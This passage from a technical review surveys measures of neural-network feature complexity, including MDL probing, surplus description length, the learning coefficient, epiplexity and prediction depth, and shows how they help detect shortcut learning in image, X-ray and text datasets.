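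It would be natural to expect complex features to depend on fewer neurons, but Fel and colleagues found no clear relationship. They measured the spread of each direction d over the n = 2,048 neurons with the Hoyer score,

(√n − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 for a direction that uses a single neuron and 0 for one that uses all neurons equally. A direction that uses 100 neurons equally scores 0.80. Some features scored close to 1 and others were widely spread, but this had no clear connection with K.

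The two results are compatible because redundancy also depends on neurons outside the feature's direction. A grass detector may use only one neuron, but if many others also respond to grass, hiding that neuron loses little information. Networks also differ in how many neurons each feature is spread over. The Kempner Institute found that directions in DINOv2 were generally spread over many neurons.

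### Counting the different features in a layer

Fel and colleagues say their redundancy result confirms a link with another measure of complexity, from *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity* (Chen, Zhou and Yan, 2023). That paper uses category theory to define the feature complexity of a layer as the largest number of features in it that are not equivalent to one another. Here a feature is a single neuron or channel, and two features are equivalent if swapping them would not change what the network computes.

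Exact duplicates are rare in trained networks, so Chen and colleagues look for near-duplicates. They compare two features m and n by their weights:

D_mn = ‖difference in incoming weights‖² + ‖difference in outgoing weights‖².

The algorithm merges the closest pair of units by adding their incoming weights and averaging their outgoing ones, then repeats. This works because a ReLU unit with doubled incoming weights has the same output as two identical units together. The algorithm stops when the smallest remaining distance exceeds a chosen fraction β of the largest. The final number of units depends on β, but counting them requires no images.

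On CIFAR-10, merging features cut VGG16, an image classifier without residual connections, to 23% of its original parameters, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8%. On ImageNet, merging could remove only about 5% of the parameters of VGG networks and 10% of ResNet50's. Of two versions of ResNet50, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%, the more accurate one lost accuracy faster as features were merged. The researchers take this as a sign that its features were more diverse.

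This measure counts different features regardless of how hard they are to compute. In the three-bit example, a layer that copies A, W and X gets a count of 3, while a layer with only the unit max(0, W + X − 1), the nonlinear step needed for W XOR X, gets a count of 1. Similarly, a thousand distinct colour detectors would get a higher count than a single detector of insect legs.

The difference also shows in how complexity changes with depth. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues' count increased over the first layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. It may well have fallen because a network that has to separate only ten classes needs fewer different features near its output. The features in the last layers are unlikely to be the easiest to compute.

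Fel and colleagues report a strong correlation between K and this measure, but their experiment used the ratio from hiding neurons. They could not have correlated K with the count, because all 10,000 of their features come from one layer, and the count is the same for every feature in a layer.

### Do the results carry over to other networks?

Apart from the comparison of branches, the findings come from one ResNet50 trained on one schedule. Fel and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could affect how complexity changes during training. Related work on transformers has examined features layer by layer but has not computed K.

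Some of this work catalogues what each layer responds to. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic method to label neurons in four vision transformers with common English words. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last, where objects, animals and plants were much more common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* labelled 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features from three vision transformers by hand and found a similar progression from colours and lines to objects.

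These catalogues support the idea that networks build complex features from simple ones, but they do not test K. A catalogue lists the features that stand out at each layer, while K depends on which layers a probe can read a particular feature from. For example, Dorszewski and colleagues found almost no colour neurons in the last layer, while Fel and colleagues found that colour features remained available to the end. These findings can both be true, because a network can carry colour forward in its residual connections without having a neuron whose best label is a colour.

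Dorszewski and colleagues also used a model trained on human ratings to score the complexity of the images that most activated each neuron. Neurons in later layers responded to more complex images. But a feature can be easy to compute even when the images that activate it look complicated. For example, a detector for green can respond to photographs of jungle.

K may be difficult to apply to language models because a simple feature can become harder to read in the middle of the network. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to recover the identity of the current token. The probes worked very well in the first layers and worst around the middle. They improved somewhat in later layers, then got worse again near the end. Averaging over layers would make the token's identity look moderately complex, even though it is simply the input. Sawmya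 and colleagues also found that features from the first layers of a Pythia model faded in the middle and partly returned at the output.

Something similar can happen to visual information. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) describes using probes on vision-language models to read an object's typical colour from greyscale pictures. In one model, Molmo, the probes' accuracy fell by the end of the visual part, but in the first layer of the language part it recovered almost to the level of the original image network.

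Features may also differ between networks. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared pairs of networks trained on ImageNet and found that in some pairs, one network relied on features that the other's activations could not predict well. Colin and colleagues found that features in networks trained without class labels, or on images with captions, tended to respond to larger and less focused regions than features in classifiers.

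Scores can even depend on how researchers prepare a layer's activations for the probe, a detail that Fel and colleagues leave out. *Where meaning lives* (2026) used linear probes to look in ten language models for 58 properties of words, such as those psychologists ask people to rate. The method of extracting a word's representation from a layer affected the results about as much as the choice of model. The last layer was never the best one for reading a property.

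## Code length and training data as measures of difficulty

Finzi and colleagues object that V-information leaves out how hard it is to find a prediction rule. Another group of measures includes this difficulty by treating a feature as hard if a learner needs a large model or many examples to predict it. These measures express both needs in bits, as the length of a message.

### Why probe accuracy can mislead

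*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) starts from a puzzle about probes on language models, which involves the "control tasks" invented by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. In a control task, each distinct word is randomly assigned a part of speech that stays the same in every sentence. "Cat" might always be a preposition, for example. Representing such tags would not help a language model predict text, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them.

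Probes can memorise random tags well. Voita and Titov trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on ELMo's layer 0, which represents each word without its context. The probe predicted real part-of-speech tags with 93.7% accuracy and random tags with 96.3%, so the random tags look easier by this measure. This is probably because a word's random tag never changes, while the real tag of a word like "run" depends on the sentence, which layer 0 leaves out. Accuracy measures how well the trained probe predicts, but not how much it had to memorise.

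### From predictions to bits

Suppose Alice has a list of inputs with their labels, and Bob has only the inputs. If they share a prediction rule p, Alice can send the label z of an input x in about −log₂ p(z | x) bits, so good predictions make the message short. But Bob doesn't have the rule at first, so the full description length must also include the bits needed to get it to him. Voita and Titov account for these bits in two ways.

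The variational code sends the weights explicitly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights that need precise values and wide for the others. The length is

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_w(zᵢ | xᵢ)],

where w is a set of weights drawn from β. The KL term measures how far β has moved from α, so a weight that stays at its prior costs nothing. Training minimises the whole sum.

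The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any predictions, at log₂ C bits each for C possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on these labels, and she uses the trained probe to send the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all n labels have arrived:

L_online = t₁ log₂ C − Σₛ Σᵢ log₂ pₛ(zᵢ | xᵢ).

Here pₛ is the probe trained on the first tₛ examples, and the inner sum runs over the next block, from tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, which takes ten rounds of training. The code is short when the probe predicts well after training on few examples.

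For example, if a learner is trained only once, on the first 100 of 1,000 binary labels, those 100 labels take 100 bits to encode for any feature. If the remaining 900 take 0.1 bits each for an easy feature, the total is 100 + 90 = 190 bits. If they take 0.6 bits each for a hard feature, the total is 100 + 540 = 640 bits. Labels that the learner cannot predict at all take 1,000 bits.

### What the code lengths showed

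The table compares real and random tags for about 950,000 words, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random | Online code, real / random | Variational code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

The random tags need a longer code than the real tags at every layer, even layer 0, where the probe predicts the random tags more accurately. They also need a larger probe. The variational code removes unneeded units, and at layer 0 it left 214 and 137 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the random tags, compared with 33 and 49 for the real ones.

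Code length also depended less than accuracy on the probe's design. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. More recently, *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies an online code and control tasks to Chronos, a time-series model.

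A second test compared trained ELMo with a version whose layers above layer 0 had random weights. On a phrase-labelling task, accuracy at layer 1 was 86.4% for the trained version and 77.6% for the random one, while the online code was nearly twice as long for the random version (1,081,000 bits, against 570,000 for the trained one). The two codes gave mostly consistent results across the seven tasks, but for named entities and for relations between words, the trained network's variational code was shorter at layer 1 than at layer 2, while its online code was slightly shorter at layer 2. Earlier work on images found that variational codes compress much worse than online ones, so the online code is probably the safer choice for visual features.

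The random tags also show that code length measures something different from the number of steps. Predicting a random tag takes one lookup in a table, so it needs little depth. But the table has an entry for every word, and no shorter rule can replace it.

### Bits spent on learning

A long code can mean that the feature took many examples to learn, or that the learner still can't predict it at the end. To separate the two, Voita and Titov subtract the bits that the final probe would need to encode the same labels, and interpret the rest as the bits needed to describe the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret of the code. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead use the final model's loss on new examples, because a model can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising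 it. On a plot of loss against the number of examples, each difference is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

| | Easy feature | Hard feature | Unpredictable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online code for 1,000 labels | 190 bits | 640 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Cost at the final loss | 100 bits | 600 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Difference | 90 bits | 40 bits | 0 bits |

The difference is larger for the easy feature than for the hard one, because it measures how much the learner has learned so far. This suits Donoway and colleagues, who want to measure how much fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) teaches a language model. But the difference is a poor measure of difficulty unless the learner eventually predicts both features equally well. Suppose the loss on the hard feature also falls to 0.1 bits, but only after 5,000 examples. The first 100 labels then take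 0.9 bits each above the final loss, and the next 4,900 take 0.5 bits each, for a difference of 2,540 bits, which correctly ranks the hard feature far above the easy one.

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, therefore fix a target loss ε in advance. If L_n is the expected loss after training on n examples, they define

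surplus description length = Σₙ max(0, L_n − ε)

ε sample complexity = the smallest n for which L_n ≤ ε.

With a target of 0.1 bits, the easy feature in the example has a sample complexity of 100 and the hard one 5,000.

Without a target loss, the ranking of layers can depend on the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues found that with 461 examples, ELMo's layer 0 had a shorter online code for parts of speech than layer 1 (885 nats compared with 1,009, where a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 474,838 examples, layer 1 had a much shorter code than layer 0, at about 53,000 nats compared with 92,000. To reach a loss of 0.1 nats, a probe on layer 1 needed 237,967 examples and one on layer 2 needed all 474,838. A probe on layer 0 never reached that loss, so the method gives only a lower bound on the number of examples it needs.

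### From activations to inputs

In all these experiments on ELMo, the learner receives activations, so a short code shows that a feature is easy to learn from a particular layer, possibly because the network has already done most of the computation. To measure the difficulty of g itself, we can give the learner the raw input x instead of f_ℓ(x) and leave the rest of the method unchanged. The learner then has to learn the whole mapping from input to feature.

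Whitney and colleagues measured how many examples a probe needed to classify handwritten digits with a loss of 0.1 nats. It needed 3,395 when given the last hidden layer of a small network trained on other images, and 31,936 when given raw pixels. The raw-pixel figure measures how hard it is to learn the digit from the image, and the difference between the two figures shows how much the network's layers reduced that difficulty.

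Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, applied an online code to raw images containing a digit, a colour and a small watermark, all of which helped predict a label. To measure the difficulty of one feature, they shuffled the others so that only this one still predicted the label, then trained new networks on larger and larger datasets. They measured the feature's difficulty as the area under the curve of loss against dataset size and above the final loss. They used these measurements to predict when a network would switch from one feature to another.

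They could shuffle only because they built the images themselves. A dictionary coefficient doesn't need shuffling, because the coefficient can be the label. With the fixed-width bell curve from earlier, the loss is the squared error plus a constant, so the score is an area under the curve of squared error. As with K, each feature should first be scaled to have variance 1. The main obstacle is computation, since scoring the 10,000 features of Fel and colleagues at ten dataset sizes would take 100,000 training runs. One network could predict all the features at once, but it could then reuse intermediate steps learned for other features to predict the hard ones, which would make them look easier.

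Code length also depends heavily on the learner. Whitney and colleagues discuss a task in which the label is the parity of a fixed but unknown subset of the input bits. A learner designed for this task can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the subset by Gaussian elimination. With 32 input bits, each new label either follows from earlier examples and adds nothing to the code, or provides an independent equation and adds one bit. At most 32 equations can be independent, so the code never exceeds 32 bits. A neural network that fails to learn the parity needs one bit for every label, so its code keeps growing with the number of examples.

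These measures also depend on what the learner knows at the start. Donoway and colleagues point out that a language model may need little fine-tuning data for a task because it already has the capability and only needs to be prompted to show it. Comparing features is therefore meaningful only if the architecture, starting weights and training method are the same.

### Does ease belong to the task or to the probe?

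Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, argue that description length measures the size of the probe, whereas ease of extraction should be a property of the task. They ask how much someone who knows the task only from a limited number of labelled examples could learn about the label from the input.

They imagine an agent that starts with a prior over prediction rules and updates it by Bayes' rule on a set d_N of N examples. Its predictions are p(z | d_N) without the input and p(z | x, d_N) with it. The Bayesian mutual information is

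I_N(x → z) = E[−log p(z | d_N)] − E[−log p(z | x, d_N)],

where the averages use the true distribution of x and z. This resembles V-information, except that the agent uses the rule it currently believes instead of the best rule in V.

Before any data arrive, the value is zero if the prior ignores x. It can also be negative. Suppose x and z are independent fair bits, but the agent's prior gives them a 2/3 chance of matching. The agent's average loss is one bit without x and 1.085 bits with it, so the value is −0.085 bits. As N grows, the value approaches Shannon's mutual information if the agent's rules include the true one (under standard conditions), and V-information if they don't. For W XOR X, the value approaches zero for an agent with only linear rules and one bit for an agent with enough hidden units.

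Pimentel and Cotterell measured this for parts of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 dataset sizes that ranged from a single example to the whole collection. When data were scarce, random word vectors gave much less information than fastText's trained word vectors. With enough English data, the random vectors gave nearly as much information about parts of speech, as the theory predicts, because both kinds of vector identify the word. BERT and similar models gave negative information about English grammatical relations on small datasets, because the probes overfitted the models' large activation vectors.

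Their main objection to code length is that it grows without limit as data are added, while Bayesian mutual information converges. Surplus description length also diverges if the target is the lowest possible loss and the agent's rules have continuous parameters, because specifying such parameters exactly takes infinitely many bits.

Both points have good answers. Code length has to keep growing only if some uncertainty about z remains, and none remains once the learner has found g exactly, because z = g(x). In the parity example, the code stops growing at 32 bits. Surplus description length also stays finite if the target loss is slightly above the lowest loss, as Whitney and colleagues recommend.

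More importantly, the value at which Bayesian mutual information settles is a poor measure of difficulty. With a rich enough set of rules, it is the ordinary mutual information, which is one bit for both A and W XOR X. Any difference in difficulty appears in how quickly the curve rises, which Pimentel and Cotterell say is what interests them. But the online code also measures this. If the agent updates after every label, the sum of I_N over the first n values of N is the expected number of bits that access to x saves. In the 1,000-label example, the information for the easy feature is 0 for the first 100 labels and 0.9 bits for each of the other 900. The total is 810 bits, which is the difference between 1,000 and 190.

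The criticism about size applies better to the variational code, which encodes the weights directly, than to the online code, which gets longer when the probe learns slowly. Pimentel and Cotterell also still depend on a probe. They used neural networks with up to two hidden layers as agents and replaced the full Bayesian update with a single best set of weights. They are right that a score for g should describe the task, but a task's difficulty is defined only relative to a particular learner.

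Limiting data doesn't limit computation either. Suppose z is the first bit of x after AES encryption with a fixed, secret 128-bit key. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows the cipher but not the key would need at most 128 bits to encode any number of labels, because its prior gives the true key a probability of 1/2¹²⁸. By code length, this feature is about as easy as a parity of 128 bits, even though no real computer could carry out the agent's update over all 2¹²⁸ possible keys.

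### How precisely the weights must be set

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. It includes a formula for the number of bits an ideal Bayesian learner spends on learning. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to connect code length with a quantity called the local learning coefficient.

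Suppose training ends at weights w*. If Alice wants to send Bob the trained network, she can send any nearby weights with almost the same loss. The larger the region of acceptable weights, the fewer bits she needs to specify weights within it. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

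Suppose there are two weights and the extra loss is w₁² + w₂². The acceptable region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect and the extra loss is just w₁², the region is a strip with width 2√ε, and λ is 1/2. If ε is cut to a quarter of its value, Alice needs two more bits in the first case and one more in the second. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. It can be lower if the loss is very flat near w*, as with w₁⁴, where λ is 1/4.

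More data justify a finer tolerance, of about 1/n for n examples. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a code exists whose length exceeds that of the best possible code by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is a whole number that also depends on the shape of the region. In a Bayesian learner, the expected extra loss after n examples is about λ/n, which also adds up to λ log n. This is the slow divergence that Pimentel and Cotterell object to. Going from a thousand examples to a million only doubles log n.

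To estimate λ, researchers let the weights wander randomly near w*, with a pull towards w* and towards low loss, and measure how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss while wandering − loss at w*),

where β sets how strongly the wandering avoids high loss. Urdshals and colleagues compared the estimates with how coarsely they could round the weights of Pythia models, with up to 6.9 billion weights, before the loss rose by 0.5. Over large parts of training, the number of rounding levels needed grew linearly with λ̂, with an R² of 0.98. They warn that the estimates are sensitive to settings such as β and probably differ from the true values.

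### Applying the coefficient to single features

The local learning coefficient describes a whole network, but an exploratory project adapted it to single features. The researchers treated the value of one feature as the network's only output. They defined the loss as the squared difference between the feature's value under altered weights and its value under the original weights. The resulting coefficient is higher when the feature depends on more weights or needs them to be more precise.

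One experiment compared 500 features from a sparse autoencoder with 500 random directions of the same length in layer 9 of the small language model GPT-2. Each feature counted as active only above a threshold of one standard deviation. The average coefficient was 60.7 for the autoencoder features and 21.9 for the random directions, and a single cut-off between them misclassified only 4 of the 1,000. Another version measures how the altered feature value changes the network's final output. Its averages were much closer (52.7 and 47.8), and its error rate was 8.5%.

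This is some evidence that the network devotes more specific machinery to dictionary features than to arbitrary directions. However, the researchers were not sure beforehand which group would score higher. A random direction mixes many features, so damage to the machinery behind any of them could change its value, which would suggest a higher coefficient for random directions.

The method was also not clearly better than a simpler test. That test measures how much the network's output changes, on the texts that activate a feature most, when the feature is replaced with its average value. It separated the groups with an error rate of 1%. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Combinations of several dictionary features would be a harder test.

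The estimates themselves are uncertain. The researchers chose the settings by hand from 32 combinations, looking for runs that behaved well, and replaced the loss L with log(1 + L) to make them more stable. Scale may also matter. In theory, multiplying the loss by a constant leaves λ unchanged, but this is not true of λ̂. If the loss is ½hw² for a single weight and the pull towards w* has strength γ, the estimate is

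λ̂ = ½·nβh / (nβh + γ),

which rises with h. Doubling a feature's values quadruples h, so a feature with a larger variance can get a higher estimate even if it depends on the same weights.

One could test the coefficient as a measure of difficulty by applying it to features of known complexity. For example, a feature that only identifies the current token should score low because it needs almost no computation. The project did not run this test. Even a reliable coefficient would describe how GPT-2 computes a feature, which may not be the simplest way.

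### Epiplexity

The encrypted feature looks easy because the Bayesian agent has unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues put a limit on computation into the definition of code length itself. For a dataset D, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within T steps. They choose the program P* that minimises

length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(D)].

The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T(D), the structural information that an observer with this much computation can extract from the data. The second term, evaluated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy H_T(D), which measures what still looks random to that observer.

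A list of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every list the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks nearly the same as coin flips to any observer limited to polynomial time. Yet the output's Shannon entropy is only the length of the random seed, and its Kolmogorov complexity is also low.

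Nobody can search through all programs, so in practice researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss in an online code. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, and adds up the bits needed to specify that data given what the student already predicts. This method is usually 2 to 10 times slower than the rough one. The rough estimates are typically several times larger, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

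Epiplexity is not a score for an input-to-feature mapping, because it describes a whole dataset. The epiplexity of a collection of photographs covers any structure that helps predict the pixels, without reference to a particular feature. The closest quantity is conditional epiplexity, S_T(z | x), which is the length of the program that minimises

length of P + E[log₂ 1/P(z | x)],

where x and z now stand for the inputs and feature values of the whole dataset.

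Even the conditional version depends on the size of the dataset, so it can change when the mapping stays the same. Suppose that a program for guessing at random takes 5 bits and one for computing W XOR X takes 30. With 20 labels, guessing takes 25 bits in total, 5 for the program and 20 for the labels. This is less than the exact program's 30, so the conditional epiplexity is 5 bits. With 100 labels, guessing takes 105 bits, so the exact program gives the smaller total and the conditional epiplexity is 30 bits. Conditional epiplexity also ignores how long the program runs, as long as it stays within T, whereas Levin's measure increases with every doubling of the running time.

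The most important difference is that a very hard feature can have low conditional epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on cellular automata, in which each cell in a row updates according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. Given a random row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 updates.

| Update rule | Conditional epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy | What the models learned |
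|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | low | low | nearly everything, quickly |
| 30 | low | high | almost nothing |
| 54 | high | medium | more and more with further training |

In all three cases the input fully determines the output. Rules 15 and 30 have similarly low epiplexity, although rule 15 is easy for the models and rule 30 is nearly impossible. The sum of the two columns, S_T(z | x) + H_T(z | x), differs between the two rules and is closer to a difficulty score. It is essentially Voita and Titov's description length, with raw inputs and a limit on computation.

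The sum also behaves more sensibly than epiplexity when the observer gets more computation. It can never rise, because every program that was allowed before is still allowed, whereas epiplexity can rise or fall. In a further experiment with rule 54, epiplexity first rose with computation as the models learned more patterns in how the cells evolve. It then fell abruptly when a model that could work through the updates one at a time became the better choice, probably because that model had learned the short program that applies the rule repeatedly.

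## Predicting and detecting shortcuts

A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on held-out images from the same source as its training data and then fail on images from elsewhere, so accuracy on the held-out images doesn't reveal the problem. Difficulty scores might reveal it, if networks tend to learn easy features over hard ones. For example, if a classifier's answer to a hard medical question is already determined in its first few layers, it is probably using a feature that is easier to compute than signs of the disease.

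### Prediction depth

The score K follows one feature through the layers, so someone has to extract the feature first. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, follow the network's decision about a single example instead. The prediction depth of an example is the earliest layer from which its final prediction can already be read and no longer changes. They measure it in three steps:

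1. Record the activations of the training images at a series of layers, including the raw input (layer 0) and the final output.
2. At each of these layers, find the 30 training images whose activations are closest to those of the example, and let their labels vote. This is a nearest-neighbour classifier.
3. Find the first layer from which every vote, up to the last, matches the network's final answer.

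Suppose the network's answer is "cat" and the votes at layers 0 to 5 are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat. The prediction depth is 3, because the match at layer 1 doesn't last. The votes only have to match the network's own answer, so an image that the network gets wrong can still have a low depth.

Baldock and colleagues tested two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and VGG16) and a fully connected one on four collections of small images. The average depth ranked the collections in a plausible order, with clothes the easiest, followed by house numbers, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the hundred of CIFAR-100. Retraining a network from different starting weights gave similar depths for the same images. The networks also tended to learn images with a low depth earlier in training. Fel and colleagues found a similar relationship between K and learning time, but both of their scores depend on a feature's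 variance, which could have produced the relationship. Prediction depth isn't multiplied by a variance, but scale could still affect both an image's depth and how early the network learns it.

An image's depth can depend on whether the network trained on it. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, holding out a different random tenth of the images each time. Images of birds flying against a blue sky had a low depth when held out, because the network quickly settled on "airplane". When the same images were in the training set with the label "bird", their depth was high. Mislabelled images followed the same pattern.

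Nearest-neighbour votes also differ from linear probes because they depend on distances. Suppose one pixel in each digit image is white for one class and black for the other. A linear probe can classify the raw images perfectly using that pixel. But with pixel values from 0 to 1, the pixel adds only 1 to the squared distance between two images from different classes, while the other pixels might add 100. The pixel would therefore have little effect on the votes until some layer amplified it.

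### Spurious features in digits and chest X-rays

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but not in the test data. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that such a feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core features, which remain predictive. They formally define a spurious feature as harmful to a network if breaking the feature's correlation with the label makes the training task harder for that network.

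They tested this by stacking two small images. The bottom image was the core feature and the top one was spurious, and in training each predicted the label perfectly. They then replaced the top image with zeros and measured how well a ResNet18 classified the bottom one. With two classes, guessing would be right half the time.

| Top image (mean depth) | Bottom image (mean depth) | Accuracy on the bottom image alone |
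|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | clothes (3.9) | 98.95% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | clothes (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5) | 98.30% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Japanese characters with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

The networks ignored the top image when it was harder and relied on it when it was easier. In the last row, where the depths are close, accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues suggest that in such cases the starting weights determine which feature the network learns.

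Next, they added a shortcut to KMNIST, a dataset of ten classes of Japanese characters, by putting a white patch in a different position for each class. A VGG16 trained on the patched images correctly classified about 8% of the original images, while one trained without patches reached about 98%.

The chest X-ray experiments used shortcuts that come from how people collect medical data. In one dataset, the Covid-19 images came from online repositories and the healthy ones from a hospital collection. In another, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images from a different one. A network can do well on either dataset by recognising the source. In both datasets, many images had prediction depths between 1 and 4 in a 121-layer network (DenseNet121). Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that affect a prediction, showed that these early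 layers responded to areas outside the lungs.

The third shortcut was more subtle. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray is a sign that someone has already made the diagnosis. On images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a network trained to detect collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 when the patients with the condition had drains and 0.74 when they didn't. (AUC is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random healthy one.)

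Murali and colleagues compared prediction depth and V-information with and without the shortcut:

| Dataset | Mean prediction depth | −H_V(y given x) |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, with drains | 53.43 | −0.1171 |
| NIH, without drains | 75.33 | −0.2321 |
| KMNIST, with patches | 1.06 | −0.0024 |
| KMNIST, without patches | 5.25 | −0.0585 |

V-information is H_V(y) − H_V(y | x), which is not the quantity in the last column. But H_V(y) is the same with and without the shortcut, so the differences in that column are differences in V-information. The shortcut adds 0.115 for the X-rays and 0.056 for the characters.

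For the characters, prediction depth is much more sensitive to the patch than V-information is. The patch cut the mean depth by 80% but raised V-information by only about 2%. V-information can't exceed the entropy of the labels, which is 3.32 bits for ten equally common classes, and it was already near that limit because VGG16 could predict the labels almost perfectly without the patch.

The evidence from the X-rays is weaker because patients with and without drains may differ in other ways, such as the severity of their condition. The NIH images also had no labels for drains, so Murali and colleagues trained a separate network to find them, using labels extracted from another hospital's written reports.

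### Warnings early in training

Prediction depth can help detect shortcuts before training ends. After one epoch on the NIH images, the distribution of prediction depths had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two peaks hardly changed during the rest of training, and Grad-CAM linked the early layers to drains and irrelevant marks. The peak at layer 88 kept growing as it gained images whose depth had at first been undefined because the votes in the last few layers were too evenly split. The other datasets with shortcuts had a high peak in the first layers by the second epoch. Accuracy and AUC did not provide a comparable warning.

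A control experiment used photographs of cows and birds. When 90% of the training images showed cows on grass or birds on water, many images had a depth of 1. The network correctly classified 97.2% of its training images but only 59.9% of test images with the backgrounds swapped. When the training backgrounds were balanced, the depths moved towards later layers and test accuracy rose to 80.2%.

But Murali and colleagues chose datasets that they knew or suspected had shortcuts, so these experiments don't show how often an early peak would be a false alarm.

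### Scores for single examples

V-information can also score one example at a time. Ethayarajh and colleagues define the pointwise V-information of an input x with label y as

PVI(x → y) = log₂ r₁(y | x) − log₂ r₀(y | ∅),

where r₁ is the best rule in V that uses the input and r₀ is the best rule without it. The average of PVI over all examples is the V-information.

Suppose two labels are equally common and a shortcut agrees with the label on 90% of examples. A decoder that can read only the shortcut assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label the shortcut indicates. PVI is then 1 + log₂ 0.9 = 0.85 bits on examples where the shortcut is right and 1 + log₂ 0.1 = −2.32 bits where it is wrong, for an average of 0.53 bits.

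Average PVI measures how easily this decoder can predict the label across the whole distribution, while the PVI of one example measures whether the decoder's usual rule works there. An example with low PVI may be an ordinary one for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label, or one that somebody mislabelled, so a low score doesn't show that the example contains a feature that takes many steps to compute. Ethayarajh and colleagues found mislabelled sentences among the ten with the lowest PVI in CoLA, a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. One was "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset marks as ungrammatical.

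Negative values also expose a gap in a proof by Murali and colleagues, who show that a large enough difference in prediction depth implies a difference in V-information. Suppose that, in a network with N layers, most examples with the shortcut settle by layer L and most without it settle after layer K. Assume also that the information available to the nearest-neighbour votes grows by between τ and ε at each layer. Their argument then requires

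(K − L)·τ > (N − K)·ε + a term for the exceptions.

Since τ is at most ε, the examples without the shortcut must settle fairly close to the output. The proof also assumes that late-settling examples with the shortcut have a PVI of at least zero, which may be false.

Researchers can find shortcuts in a dataset by removing everything except one suspicious part of the input and measuring the information that remains. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the label should depend on both sentences, but Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the second sentence alone gave BERT about half of the usable information. In a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, 50 offensive words contained 0.490 of the 0.724 bits of information that BERT could use.

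Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to human preferences between pairs of Reddit responses, data that developers can use to train chatbots. The difference in length alone carried 0.066 bits about which response people preferred, compared with 0.117 for the full text. They then removed the pairs in which one response was twice as long as the other. A language model trained on the remaining pairs gave answers averaging 57 words instead of 109, with almost no loss of accuracy at identifying preferred responses. This method requires someone to suspect length already, whereas prediction depth can indicate a possible shortcut without anyone naming a feature.

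### Which feature will a language model use?

In Murali and colleagues' stacked images, the top image always matched the label during training, so nothing in the data favored the core feature. Real training data usually include some counterexamples to a shortcut. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether a feature's difficulty, measured by the length of an online code, predicts how many counterexamples a network needs to avoid the shortcut.

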